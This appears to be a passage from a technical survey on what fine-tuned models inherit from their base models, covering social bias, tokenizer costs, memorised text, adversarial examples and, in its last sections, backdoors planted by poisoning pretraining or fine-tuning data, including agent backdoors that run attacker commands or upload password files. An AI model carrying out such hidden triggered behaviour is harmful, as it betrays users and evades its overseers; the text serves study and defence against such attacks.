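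The researchers altered the base model before fine-tuning. They added noise to its representations of words, subtracted the directions associated with bias, or replaced all the weights with random ones. In most cases, the bias of the finished classifier barely changed. Even with random weights, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the pattern from the pretrained model. This is strong evidence that the roughly 400,000 biographies used for fine-tuning were enough to produce the bias on their own. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64, but the classifier without pretraining was also much less accurate, at 67.4% compared with 94.3%.

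A regression gave similar results. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct answers for women to correct answers for men. Reducing the base model's gender bias by as much as the mitigation did for nurses changed this ratio by only 0.5%. In the toxicity task, a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group was associated with 6.3% more false alarms about that group. A one-standard-deviation increase in the base model's negativity towards the group was associated with 3.7% more, so the base model did have some influence in this task.

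Two simple attempts to solve the problem by cleaning the fine-tuning data failed. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation hardly changed the pretrained classifier. Steed and colleagues also removed every comment that mentioned particular identity terms, such as "gay". The pretrained classifier's pattern of bias still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern, compared with a negligible 0.09 for classifiers without pretraining. The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic.

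Removing every mention of a group from the fine-tuning data also removes the harmless examples that could correct the base model's prejudice, so the prejudice persists. Debiasing only the base model accomplishes little, because fine-tuning on data with the same stereotype teaches it again.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024), a follow-up at the bank Wells Fargo, repeated both tasks with BERT and again found that the fine-tuning data had more influence than the base model. Balancing the pronouns did not help, but removing from the biographies the 75 words that BERT's representations placed closest to "he" and "she" reduced the pretrained model's bias for every occupation. Removing identity terms from the toxicity data still worked only without pretraining, so the paper's title overstates its results.

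Reducing bias before the final fine-tuning can also help. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa on one hate speech dataset while penalising it for relying on group names such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned it on another hate speech dataset without the penalty. Their main measure takes the difference between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate, and adds up the sizes of these differences over 25 group names, so lower scores are better.

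| Training before the final fine-tuning | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Hate speech without the penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Hate speech with the penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| None, but with the penalty in the final fine-tuning | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The two datasets came from Stormfront and Gab. The improvement carried over, but most of it came from the extra training on hate speech rather than from the penalty. The penalty accounted for only 1.8 and 1.4 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Its effect was clearer when both stages used halves of the same dataset, where the score fell from 17.7 to 10.0. In a test of gender bias on a different pair of tasks, the mitigated model ended up more biased than one without the extra stage.

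Correcting the base model therefore seems to help most when the later task is similar, and Jin and colleagues say it doesn't work as well as correcting the model directly on the final task. But one organisation can correct the base model once for many downstream developers, who may lack the necessary data on sensitive characteristics.

A developer who adapts a model only by prompting adds no training data to counter the base model's bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, found that models' bias before and after prompting was strongly correlated. The correlations were at least 0.94 for gender when models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering. None of the debiasing prompts tested worked consistently.

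### Vocabulary, missing knowledge and memorised text

A fine-tuned model also inherits its base model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers set the tokenizer's vocabulary before pretraining, and the model learns its weights for that vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the tokenizer unchanged, and a developer who replaces it has to retrain the model's input layer.

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured how much this disadvantages speakers of different languages. It counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, then divided each count by the English count to get a premium. A premium of 2 means that the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English. The table shows some of the results for four tokenizers.

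| Language | Mistral 7B (2023) | Qwen 2.5 (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | OpenAI's o200k (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1.62 | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Chinese | 1.52 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Hindi | 5.54 | 5.15 | 2.97 | 1.53 |
| Yoruba | 4.75 | 4.24 | 4.49 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 8.30 | 3.83 | 7.69 | 6.76 |

If a provider charges by the token, an Amharic service that uses the o200k tokenizer pays almost seven times as much as an English one for the same text. A 128,000-token context window also holds only as much Amharic as would fill about 19,000 tokens in English. Fine-tuning on Amharic may improve the answers, but it doesn't change these figures. Choosing Qwen 2.5 as the base model would reduce the ratio of Amharic to English tokens to 3.83.

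The figures come from a single legal text and from tokenizers that are at least two years old. Câmara founded a company that is developing a competing design, and declares this as a conflict of interest. But the text and tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the count. Câmara also cites a 2026 proposal by Churchill and Skiena to add vocabulary to existing models, which reduced the premium for 12 languages with little training data.

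Fine-tuning can change a model's style more easily than it can fill gaps in its knowledge. A base model trained on little text about a country's laws will have little knowledge of them. Câmara cites experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and their rate of false statements rose roughly in proportion to the number of new facts they learned. A developer who tries to fill a gap this way could therefore make the model less reliable on other subjects.

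Base models also memorise some of their training text word for word. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders can extract such passages, which may contain private or copyrighted material. Câmara lists memorised text among the things that derivatives inherit but did not test how much of it survives fine-tuning. The study suggests giving a model the opening of a well-known text and measuring how much of the rest it reproduces exactly. Running this check on both the base model and the derivative would show how much was inherited.

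### Which tendencies follow the base

Studies that follow models through training suggest that whether a tendency survives fine-tuning depends on the tendency. The largest of these, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 780 saved versions of models from several families. Social biases appeared very early in pretraining, and their overall level stayed stable through midtraining and fine-tuning, although some types shifted slightly. The apparent conflict with the classifier studies may come from the fine-tuning data. Those studies used labelled examples that carried the relevant bias, while general instruction data may contain little that bears on a given stereotype.

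Reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, can also inherit values from their base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way. A fine-tuned model could therefore pick up tendencies from its reward model's base as well as from its own.

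Agreeing with the user depends much more on fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, made a model answer incorrectly when it could otherwise answer correctly. The rate was 5.3% in the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The base model's internal activity already contained a weak trace of the tendency, which fine-tuning amplified three to five times.

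Fine-tuning also seems to be what makes language models take sides in international disputes. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models from American, French and Chinese laboratories with their chat versions, and concluded that fine-tuning had introduced the geopolitical bias. The comparison used multiple-choice questions, which base models often handle badly, so it may have missed some bias the base models already had.

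The cross-tuning result for cognitive biases may not extend to current reasoning models. Itzhak and colleagues used only supervised instruction data, with no reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that fine-tuning made models worse at matching human behaviour in psychology experiments, especially in reasoning tasks, and that the gap was wider in newer models. The paper suggests that base models pick up human shortcuts in judgement and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them.

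A fine-tuned model keeps its base model's tokenizer almost unchanged and probably keeps most of its gaps in knowledge. It also tends to keep the base model's broad social associations and its choices in unfamiliar situations when the fine-tuning data contains little about them. Fine-tuning has more influence over tendencies that its examples or rewards bear on directly, such as how the model labels a biography, whether it agrees with a user or how it reasons through a problem. A developer can use these patterns to decide what to test first, though exceptions are common.

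## Sensitivity to altered inputs after fine-tuning

Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. A fine-tuned model may share its base model's weakness to them because both models respond to many of the same patterns.

An attacker who has a model's weights can find a harmful alteration by using the gradient of the loss. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attack changes the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step:

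altered input = input + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each number in the gradient, so every number in the input moves by ε. In a linear model, this shifts the prediction by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, or one brightness level, nobody will see the change, but the prediction moves by 5.9. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times and keep the total change within a limit.

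### Useful patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the weakness to non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label in the training data, but that an attacker can change without a person noticing. Suppose the labels y are +1 and −1, and φ(x) measures how strongly a pattern in input x points to +1. The definition compares two averages:

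usefulness = average of y × φ(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y × φ(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ

If a fur texture has a usefulness of 0.2 and an invisible change can shift its score by 0.5, its robust usefulness is −0.3, so an attacker can make the texture point to the wrong label. An ear shape with a usefulness of 1, whose score the same change can shift by only 0.1, has a robust usefulness of 0.9.

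In the main experiment behind this theory, researchers altered pictures until a model mistook them for another category, then relabelled them with that wrong category. A new model trained only on these pictures still recognised many ordinary test pictures correctly, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really predict the category. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result but found that it doesn't explain every adversarial example. Some exploit quirks of one set of weights and rarely work on a network of the same design trained from a different random start. A derivative starts from its base model's weights, so it might share these quirks, but the study compared only separately trained networks.

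### Fine-tuned classifiers and classifiers trained from scratch

In *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on seven datasets, either from random weights or by fine-tuning a model pretrained on ImageNet. They then altered the test pictures using a ten-step attack with a tight limit on the size of the changes. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary pictures, then on the altered ones, for five of the datasets.

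| Dataset | From scratch | Frozen-feature fine-tuning | Full-network fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% → 40.2% | 86.5% → 3.4% | 89.8% → 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.3% → 56.0% | 88.0% → 8.2% | 92.0% → 27.9% |
| Food | 74.5% → 28.2% | 58.6% → 0.7% | 78.9% → 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% → 57.3% | 78.5% → 0.0% | 95.5% → 1.3% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 100% → 99.9% | 59.6% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 2.9% |

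On pets, the attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained from scratch by about a third and that of the fully fine-tuned network by more than four-fifths. A developer who compared only their accuracy on unaltered images would choose the more fragile network. The letters are the clearest case because the researchers generated 1,000 training pictures per letter, enough that pretraining did not improve accuracy. It still removed almost all the robustness.

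The researchers also tried four other combinations of attack and limit. The fine-tuned networks did worse than those trained from scratch in 26 of 28 comparisons, although the researchers state that they did worse on every combination. In one of the two exceptions, on flowers, the fine-tuned network kept 11.4% accuracy under attack, while the network trained from scratch kept 3.5%.

These comparisons show that pretraining made the networks more fragile, but not that particular features carried over. To test whether features did carry over, the researchers used universal perturbations, which are single patterns that make a network give a chosen answer for most pictures they are added to. A pattern made for the fine-tuned letter network looked like noise to people, but the network identified the pattern alone as the letter A with 100% confidence. The corresponding pattern for the network trained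 from scratch showed recognisable parts of the letter. The noise-like pattern also worked from the start of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the letters.

Finally, the researchers used the ImageNet base model itself to make patterns, which they added to pictures from the new tasks. Accuracy fell clearly in the fine-tuned networks and hardly at all in those trained from scratch. This is the paper's best evidence of inheritance, because the attack used nothing from the fine-tuned networks.

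The loss of robustness tended to be larger when the new pictures differed more from ImageNet, and it was smaller in larger networks. Averaged over the seven datasets, accuracy on altered pictures rose from 16.7% with ResNet-18 to 29.6% with a network more than ten times its size. The choice of pretraining data also affected accuracy under attack. A base pretrained on ten ImageNet animal categories led to 75.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures of pets and 17.0% on altered ones, while a base pretrained on the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures led to 62.9% and 26.5%.

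### A remedy that starts with the base model

Zhang, Sang and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The base model's maker trains it on altered pictures with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. The downstream developer then adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for steepness, the largest change in the network's internal features for a given small change in the picture. Steepness on the letters was 367.4 for features from ImageNet and 32.9 for features learned from the letters themselves.

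With both stages, accuracy on altered pictures of pets rose from 15.7% to 77.7%, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 89.8% to 86.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on altered pictures rose from 1.3% to 88.6% with no loss on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures of cars fell much more, from 81.3% to 64.8%.

Most of the improvement on the pets dataset came from the base model. Adversarial training during pretraining alone brought accuracy on altered pictures to 75.4%. Adversarial training during fine-tuning alone brought it to only 31.6%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped to 40.3%. On some other datasets, including CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning alone worked well. A downstream developer can therefore sometimes fix this weakness, but may depend on the base model's maker when there are few training pictures.

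### When fine-tuning makes a model more robust

In an earlier paper, *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about attackers with full access. They pretrained a small network on photographs of house numbers and fine-tuned it on 600 handwritten digits. Under FGSM, its accuracy was 84.96%, compared with 50.86% for a network trained on the 600 digits alone. Fine-tuning also improved robustness in the other four pairs of tasks.

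The weakness of FGSM, which takes only one step, doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the 2023 paper also used FGSM and the fine-tuned network did worse on all seven datasets at the tighter of its two limits. Differences in how similar the tasks were are a more likely reason. The 2020 experiments went from digits to digits or between similar sets of small photographs, with little new data in most cases. In the 2023 paper, the largest losses came where the new task least resembled the old one. Fine-tuning may therefore improve robustness when the tasks are similar and a network trained from scratch would have too few examples.

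The 2020 study also tested an attacker who could see the base model but not the derivative. The researchers pretrained a network on one set of handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on 74 digits from another, and attacked it with pictures altered to fool the base model. The derivative's accuracy fell to 17.53%. When they trained the two networks separately and repeated the attack, accuracy stayed above 80%. The alterations made on the base model lowered the derivative's accuracy more than FGSM applied directly to the derivative. An attacker with full access could use those alterations too, so the direct FGSM test had overstated the derivative's robustness.

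### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

Robustness also depends on the method and length of fine-tuning. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked a vision transformer through fine-tuning with seven methods. On Caltech-256, a set of pictures in 256 categories, four of the methods reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robustness to a 15-step attack peaked at about 25% around training step 400, then fell to about 10%. A developer who keeps training for the last few points of accuracy may lose more than half of the model's peak robustness.

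Full-network and frozen-feature fine-tuning both scored below average for combined accuracy and robustness on all five datasets, while LoRA scored above average on four. The best method differed between simple and difficult tasks.

Li and colleagues suggest that the later decline comes from non-robust features in the new data, whereas the 2023 paper traced such features to the base model. Both sources could contribute, since the universal perturbations are direct evidence that the base model is one source but don't rule out that more features were learned during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues had no networks trained from scratch for comparison, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a model learned a particular feature.

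### Losing robustness that the base model had

Fine-tuning may also remove useful robustness from a base model, much as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, the Robustness Inheritance Benchmark, to measure this. The benchmark tests models on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches, cartoons and objects at odd angles, rather than pictures that an attacker has altered to fool a particular model.

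The benchmark has eight datasets related to ImageNet. Researchers fine-tune a model on one, measure the change in its accuracy on the other seven, and repeat this for each dataset. The score is the average change in percentage points. All the models in the table had the same transformer design and some earlier training on ImageNet itself. "Before" and "after" are average accuracies, calculated from the published results.

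| Main pretraining data | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, over a million pictures | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
| LAION-2B, two billion pictures with captions | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

The base model that scored higher before fine-tuning scored far lower than the other afterwards, but the size of its drop depended heavily on the training settings. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points, which would leave it at about 56.7%. That would still be well above the ImageNet model's 44.0% in the table, although models pretrained on the largest datasets still ranked last for preserving robustness.

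Changing fewer weights also helped. Under the original settings, the LAION-2B model lost 3.6 points with LoRA and 2.0 with frozen-feature fine-tuning. In the 2023 paper, however, freezing the features left networks more vulnerable to attack than full-network fine-tuning did. Freezing preserves what the base model learned, including useful abilities such as recognising sketches and weaknesses such as sensitivity to invisible patterns, so a developer has to test for both.

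### Language models of different sizes

Attackers can alter a language model's input by swapping words for synonyms, instead of adjusting pixels as they would in an image. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a classifier to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. They fine-tuned some models only on 600 examples of the target task, and others first on 12,000 examples of one of the other tasks. Both groups started from pretrained models, so the study measures the effect of the extra fine-tuning stage, not of pretraining.

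For the smallest GPT-2 model, the extra stage raised accuracy on gender bias from 76.3% to 79.1% but also raised the attack success rate from 39.7% to 47.8%. Turbal and colleagues tested each model on 12 combinations of training sequence and attack. The success rate rose in all 12 for RoBERTa and in 8 for its larger version, in 11 and 9 for the two sizes of BERT, and in 10, 11 and 6 for three sizes of GPT-2. They conclude that the effect is weaker in larger models. The trend is uneven, though, since the larger RoBERTa had the biggest relative increase of any model on political bias. For three models with over a billion weights, the rate rose in 5, 7 and 9 combinations, but the researchers trained these with LoRA, so size wasn't the only difference.

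Other studies also found no consistent benefit from model size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger fine-tuned classifiers were not always more robust, although larger safety-trained Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased.

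### A circuit that security training reused

Fine-tuning can also create a new weakness by changing how a model uses something it inherited. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) looked for the circuit that Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built on Llama 3.1, uses to classify Windows scripts as malicious or harmless. A circuit here is the small set of internal components that cause the decision.

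Fetterman swapped the model's internal activity between matched malicious and harmless scripts and measured how the decision changed. Intervening on four components in one layer cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" by 81% and reversed the answer in 87 of 293 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the same early component and the same later layer, but relied on more components and weighted them differently. Security training therefore seems to have concentrated an existing circuit instead of building a new one.

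On 74 matched pairs of ordinary scripts, the security model scored 100% and Llama 95.3%. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, for example by using a command's short name or changing its capitalisation. The security model missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, and Llama missed none. In the misses Fetterman examined most closely, the inherited components still signalled "malicious", but later calculations reversed the signal. An instruction to judge the script's overall purpose fixed one kind of miss but increased others.

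The misses came from groups of only four to six scripts, so 19 in 153 is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The security model and the Llama model in the comparison were also trained separately from the same pretrained Llama, so Meta's own instruction training could account for part of the difference.

### The base model as a stand-in for a private derivative

A company may keep its fine-tuned model private, but if the base model is public, outsiders have a close copy of it. The two-weight model used earlier shows why this helps an attacker. Its base weights were (2, 3), and fine-tuning on a single example changed them to (1, 3). An attacker who can change each input by at most ε does the most to lower the base model's prediction by subtracting ε from both inputs, which lowers it by 5ε. The same change is also the most damaging one for the fine-tuned model, lowering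 its prediction by 4ε, because fine-tuning changed the size of a weight but not its sign. Fine-tuning on both examples gave the weights (1, 0), and the change lowers that model's prediction by only ε.

Attackers can try as many alterations as they like on the base model, while the company sees only the few inputs they finally send to its product. For language models, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that inputs that defeat a base model's safeguards work better on models derived from it than on unrelated models.

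An attack designed for one model can work better on another if the two share only the type of pretraining. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of faked faces, using six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They altered 2,000 fake pictures to fool each detector and tested them on all the others. Under one of two attacks, the success rate was about 21 percentage points higher between detectors with the same kind of pretraining than between comparable detectors with different kinds.

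Testers can also use a public base this way. An outside auditor can search it for weaknesses and then check them on the private product with a few queries. Results depend heavily on the choice of stand-in. In Mamede and colleagues' study, the average success rate across stand-ins was 7.2% for one attack and 19.5% for the other. When the researchers counted a picture as a success if any permitted stand-in and either attack produced a version that fooled the target, the rate was 64.5%. The permitted stand-ins did not include any with the target's exact design or its full set of fake training pictures. A tester who tries one poorly matched stand-in could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

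Failing to find an attack that works on the base model is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model is safe. Testing the rewritten scripts on Llama alone would have revealed none of the security model's 19 misses. A tester with access to both models can learn more by comparing them. Fetterman removed the command names from malicious scripts and measured how each model's confidence changed. For one family of commands, Llama became less confident that the scripts were malicious, while the security model became more confident. The comparison identified that family as a risk before anyone had written an evasive version, but it did not single out the other commands whose rewritten forms also fooled the security model.

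## Hidden behaviour planted in a base model

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a base model can choose a trigger that nobody else is likely to try. A downstream developer can therefore inherit the backdoor from a model that passes every ordinary test. Sensitivity to altered inputs, by contrast, arises by accident, and a tester can search for it.

### Why ordinary tests and clean data miss a backdoor

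*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a developer who downloads a base model and checks its accuracy on held-out test data. An attacker who wants people to use the model will make sure it scores well on such tests. Adding more ordinary tests barely helps, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary inputs, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it.

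Fine-tuning on clean data can fail for the same reason. Suppose the two-weight model from earlier has a third input, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and an attacker has set its weight to −10. Fine-tuning on the examples (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), both with label 1, takes the first two weights from (2, 3) to (1, 0), as before. The third weight stays at −10 because its input is 0 in both examples. The fine-tuned model predicts 1 for (1, 0, 0), but adding the trigger changes the prediction to −9.

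Language models come close to this case when the trigger is a rare word. They store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, note that a rare word's embedding gets almost no gradient from fine-tuning data and so hardly changes. The layers that turn the embedding into the planted behaviour do change, because ordinary text uses them too. Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor by accident, depending on how the data's gradients overlap with those of the planted behaviour.

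### Early demonstrations

Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs. When a stop sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, the classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by less than 1%. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the new classifier performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. A classifier with new labels can't give the planted answer, so the backdoor survived as a general loss of accuracy.

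Kurita and colleagues showed that a backdoor planted in a pretrained language model can survive fine-tuning. They altered BERT so that a rare string such as "cf" would make it judge any text favourably, then fine-tuned it on clean sentences from film reviews. In 11 of 12 versions of the attack, the trigger made the model classify at least 99.8% of negative sentences as positive, compared with 4.2% for a model without the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was between 90.8% and 93.1% in these versions, and 92.9% without the backdoor. In the remaining version, the trigger worked on only 14.5% of sentences, and accuracy on ordinary sentences fell to 83.1%, a drop that a developer might have noticed.

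The attacker in these tests knew the developer's task and had either the same fine-tuning data or data for a similar task. Someone who attacks a general-purpose base model usually can't predict what thousands of developers will do with it.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

An attacker can poison pretraining just by getting text into the web pages that a model's maker collects. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site saves the copies that model makers download. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculate that the altered text would make up 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an earlier model family from Ai2.

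Researchers pretrained models with 600 million to seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens. A simulated attacker supplied 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. Each model learned one of four planted behaviours and then went through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
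| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Models above one billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a certain product or false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

A planted preference for a product or a false fact affects every user who asks about the subject, so it isn't a backdoor, and a tester who happened to ask could notice it. The backdoor that made models write gibberish was invisible without its trigger, because poisoned models wrote text as fluent as clean models did when the trigger was absent.

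The content of the fine-tuning data may explain why only one behaviour disappeared. Safety data contains many harmful requests with safe replies, so it directly reduces a model's readiness to answer such requests. Ordinary instruction data doesn't teach a model what to do after an unknown trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models, which had seen only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining data, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. With the trigger present, the poisoned models often produced broken text, so fine-tuning had not restored normal behaviour.

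For gibberish, the researchers also tried smaller amounts of poisoned text. The lowest share that clearly survived fine-tuning was 0.001%, or one million tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that attacking a larger model took about the same number of poisoned documents as attacking a smaller one. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models more clean data, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 100, the attack failed. With 250, or about 420,000 tokens, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger. These documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so expressing the poison needed as a fixed percentage can make an attack on a large model look harder than it is. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would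 need 260 million tokens to poison a dataset of 260 billion.

A larger clean dataset therefore did not weaken the attack. This result is for a very simple behaviour, measured before any fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more documents.

They also tested whether additional clean pretraining removes a backdoor. They planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success rate declined only slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into the training data. In a related run, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would remove only about as much as going from 10 to 100. Phrases that resembled the trigger soon stopped working while the trigger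 itself still worked, so a tester was less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

Training directly against the planted behaviour was much more effective. After training on 2,000 German questions answered in English, the backdoor in Pythia almost never worked. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose such examples deliberately, but safety training may have the same effect on backdoors that make a model give harmful answers.

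In the newest experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models with up to four billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then put the models through a longer series of clean training stages, consisting of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

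In the largest model, the backdoor survived all three stages. The attack success rate was 92.7% with a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request and 10.5% with a rare string that an attacker had to insert. In the smallest model, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1%. A test case counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, so 92.7% could correspond to only about 8% per attempt. On ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned versions of the largest model averaged 58.5% and the clean version 58.3%.

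The attack's success rate was low straight after pretraining and rose when supervised fine-tuning taught the models the agent's format. Even a developer who knew the trigger could have tried it on the base model and wrongly concluded that the model was harmless.

Hu and colleagues also cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive fine-tuning. But Souly and colleagues state that they did not test realistic fine-tuning, and their pretraining backdoor nearly disappeared in the one test that targeted the planted behaviour.

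### Backdoors planted by later fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes a modified model can train a backdoor into it directly. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, did this to three coding models from the Qwen family. A certain comment in a program, the trigger, made the models try to upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. To imitate an unsuspecting developer, the researchers then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of an agent solving programming tasks, then applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 inputs containing the trigger.

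| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect even though its data lacked the trigger. The two tasks were closely related, since both involved choosing a command while reading code. Zhan and colleagues found that the gradients for clean coding data initially worked against the backdoor in all three models, which fits the inner-product relation. Fine-tuning on unrelated material might have removed less of the effect.

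Reinforcement learning changed each rate by at most one case in 100. One likely reason is that the practice tasks did not contain the trigger, so the planted command never appeared and never earned a low score. The stage was also much gentler, with 150 steps instead of 3,000 and a learning rate at most a hundredth as high. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at removing backdoors. When the researchers placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in each task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test cases this could be chance.

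The kind of additional data seemed to matter more than the amount of training. For the seven-billion-weight model, another 3,100 steps on the same records lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. From there, 3,100 steps on new records lowered it to 2%. Unlike the original records, the new ones came from failed attempts at the tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

The surviving share also depended on the experimental design. In an earlier version, where the datasets for planting, testing and clean training partly overlapped, supervised fine-tuning left rates of 40% in the seven-billion-weight model and 49% in the three-billion-weight one. An attacker can also deliberately make the behaviour more likely to survive, so the rates in the table are not an upper limit.

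Planting the backdoor clearly damaged the largest model. The original solved 101 of 300 programming problems, and the backdoored version solved 20. A developer who compared the downloaded model with published scores for the original would have noticed that something was wrong, but wouldn't have known the cause. The smaller originals solved none of the problems in this setup, so we can't tell from them whether the damage is typical. Hu and colleagues' models had no such loss, perhaps because they learned the backdoor along with everything else during pretraining.

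Other results differ widely on how persistent backdoors planted by fine-tuning are. Souly and colleagues planted one in Llama 3.1 8B that made the model answer harmful requests, and 100,000 clean examples reduced its success to almost zero. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. According to Souly and colleagues, those backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

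### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who knew a backdoor's trigger could train the model to ignore it. One proposed defence against a backdoor with an unknown trigger is to plant a second backdoor with a known one, then train the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping that the original backdoor disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, as an agent with tools for files, email and banking.

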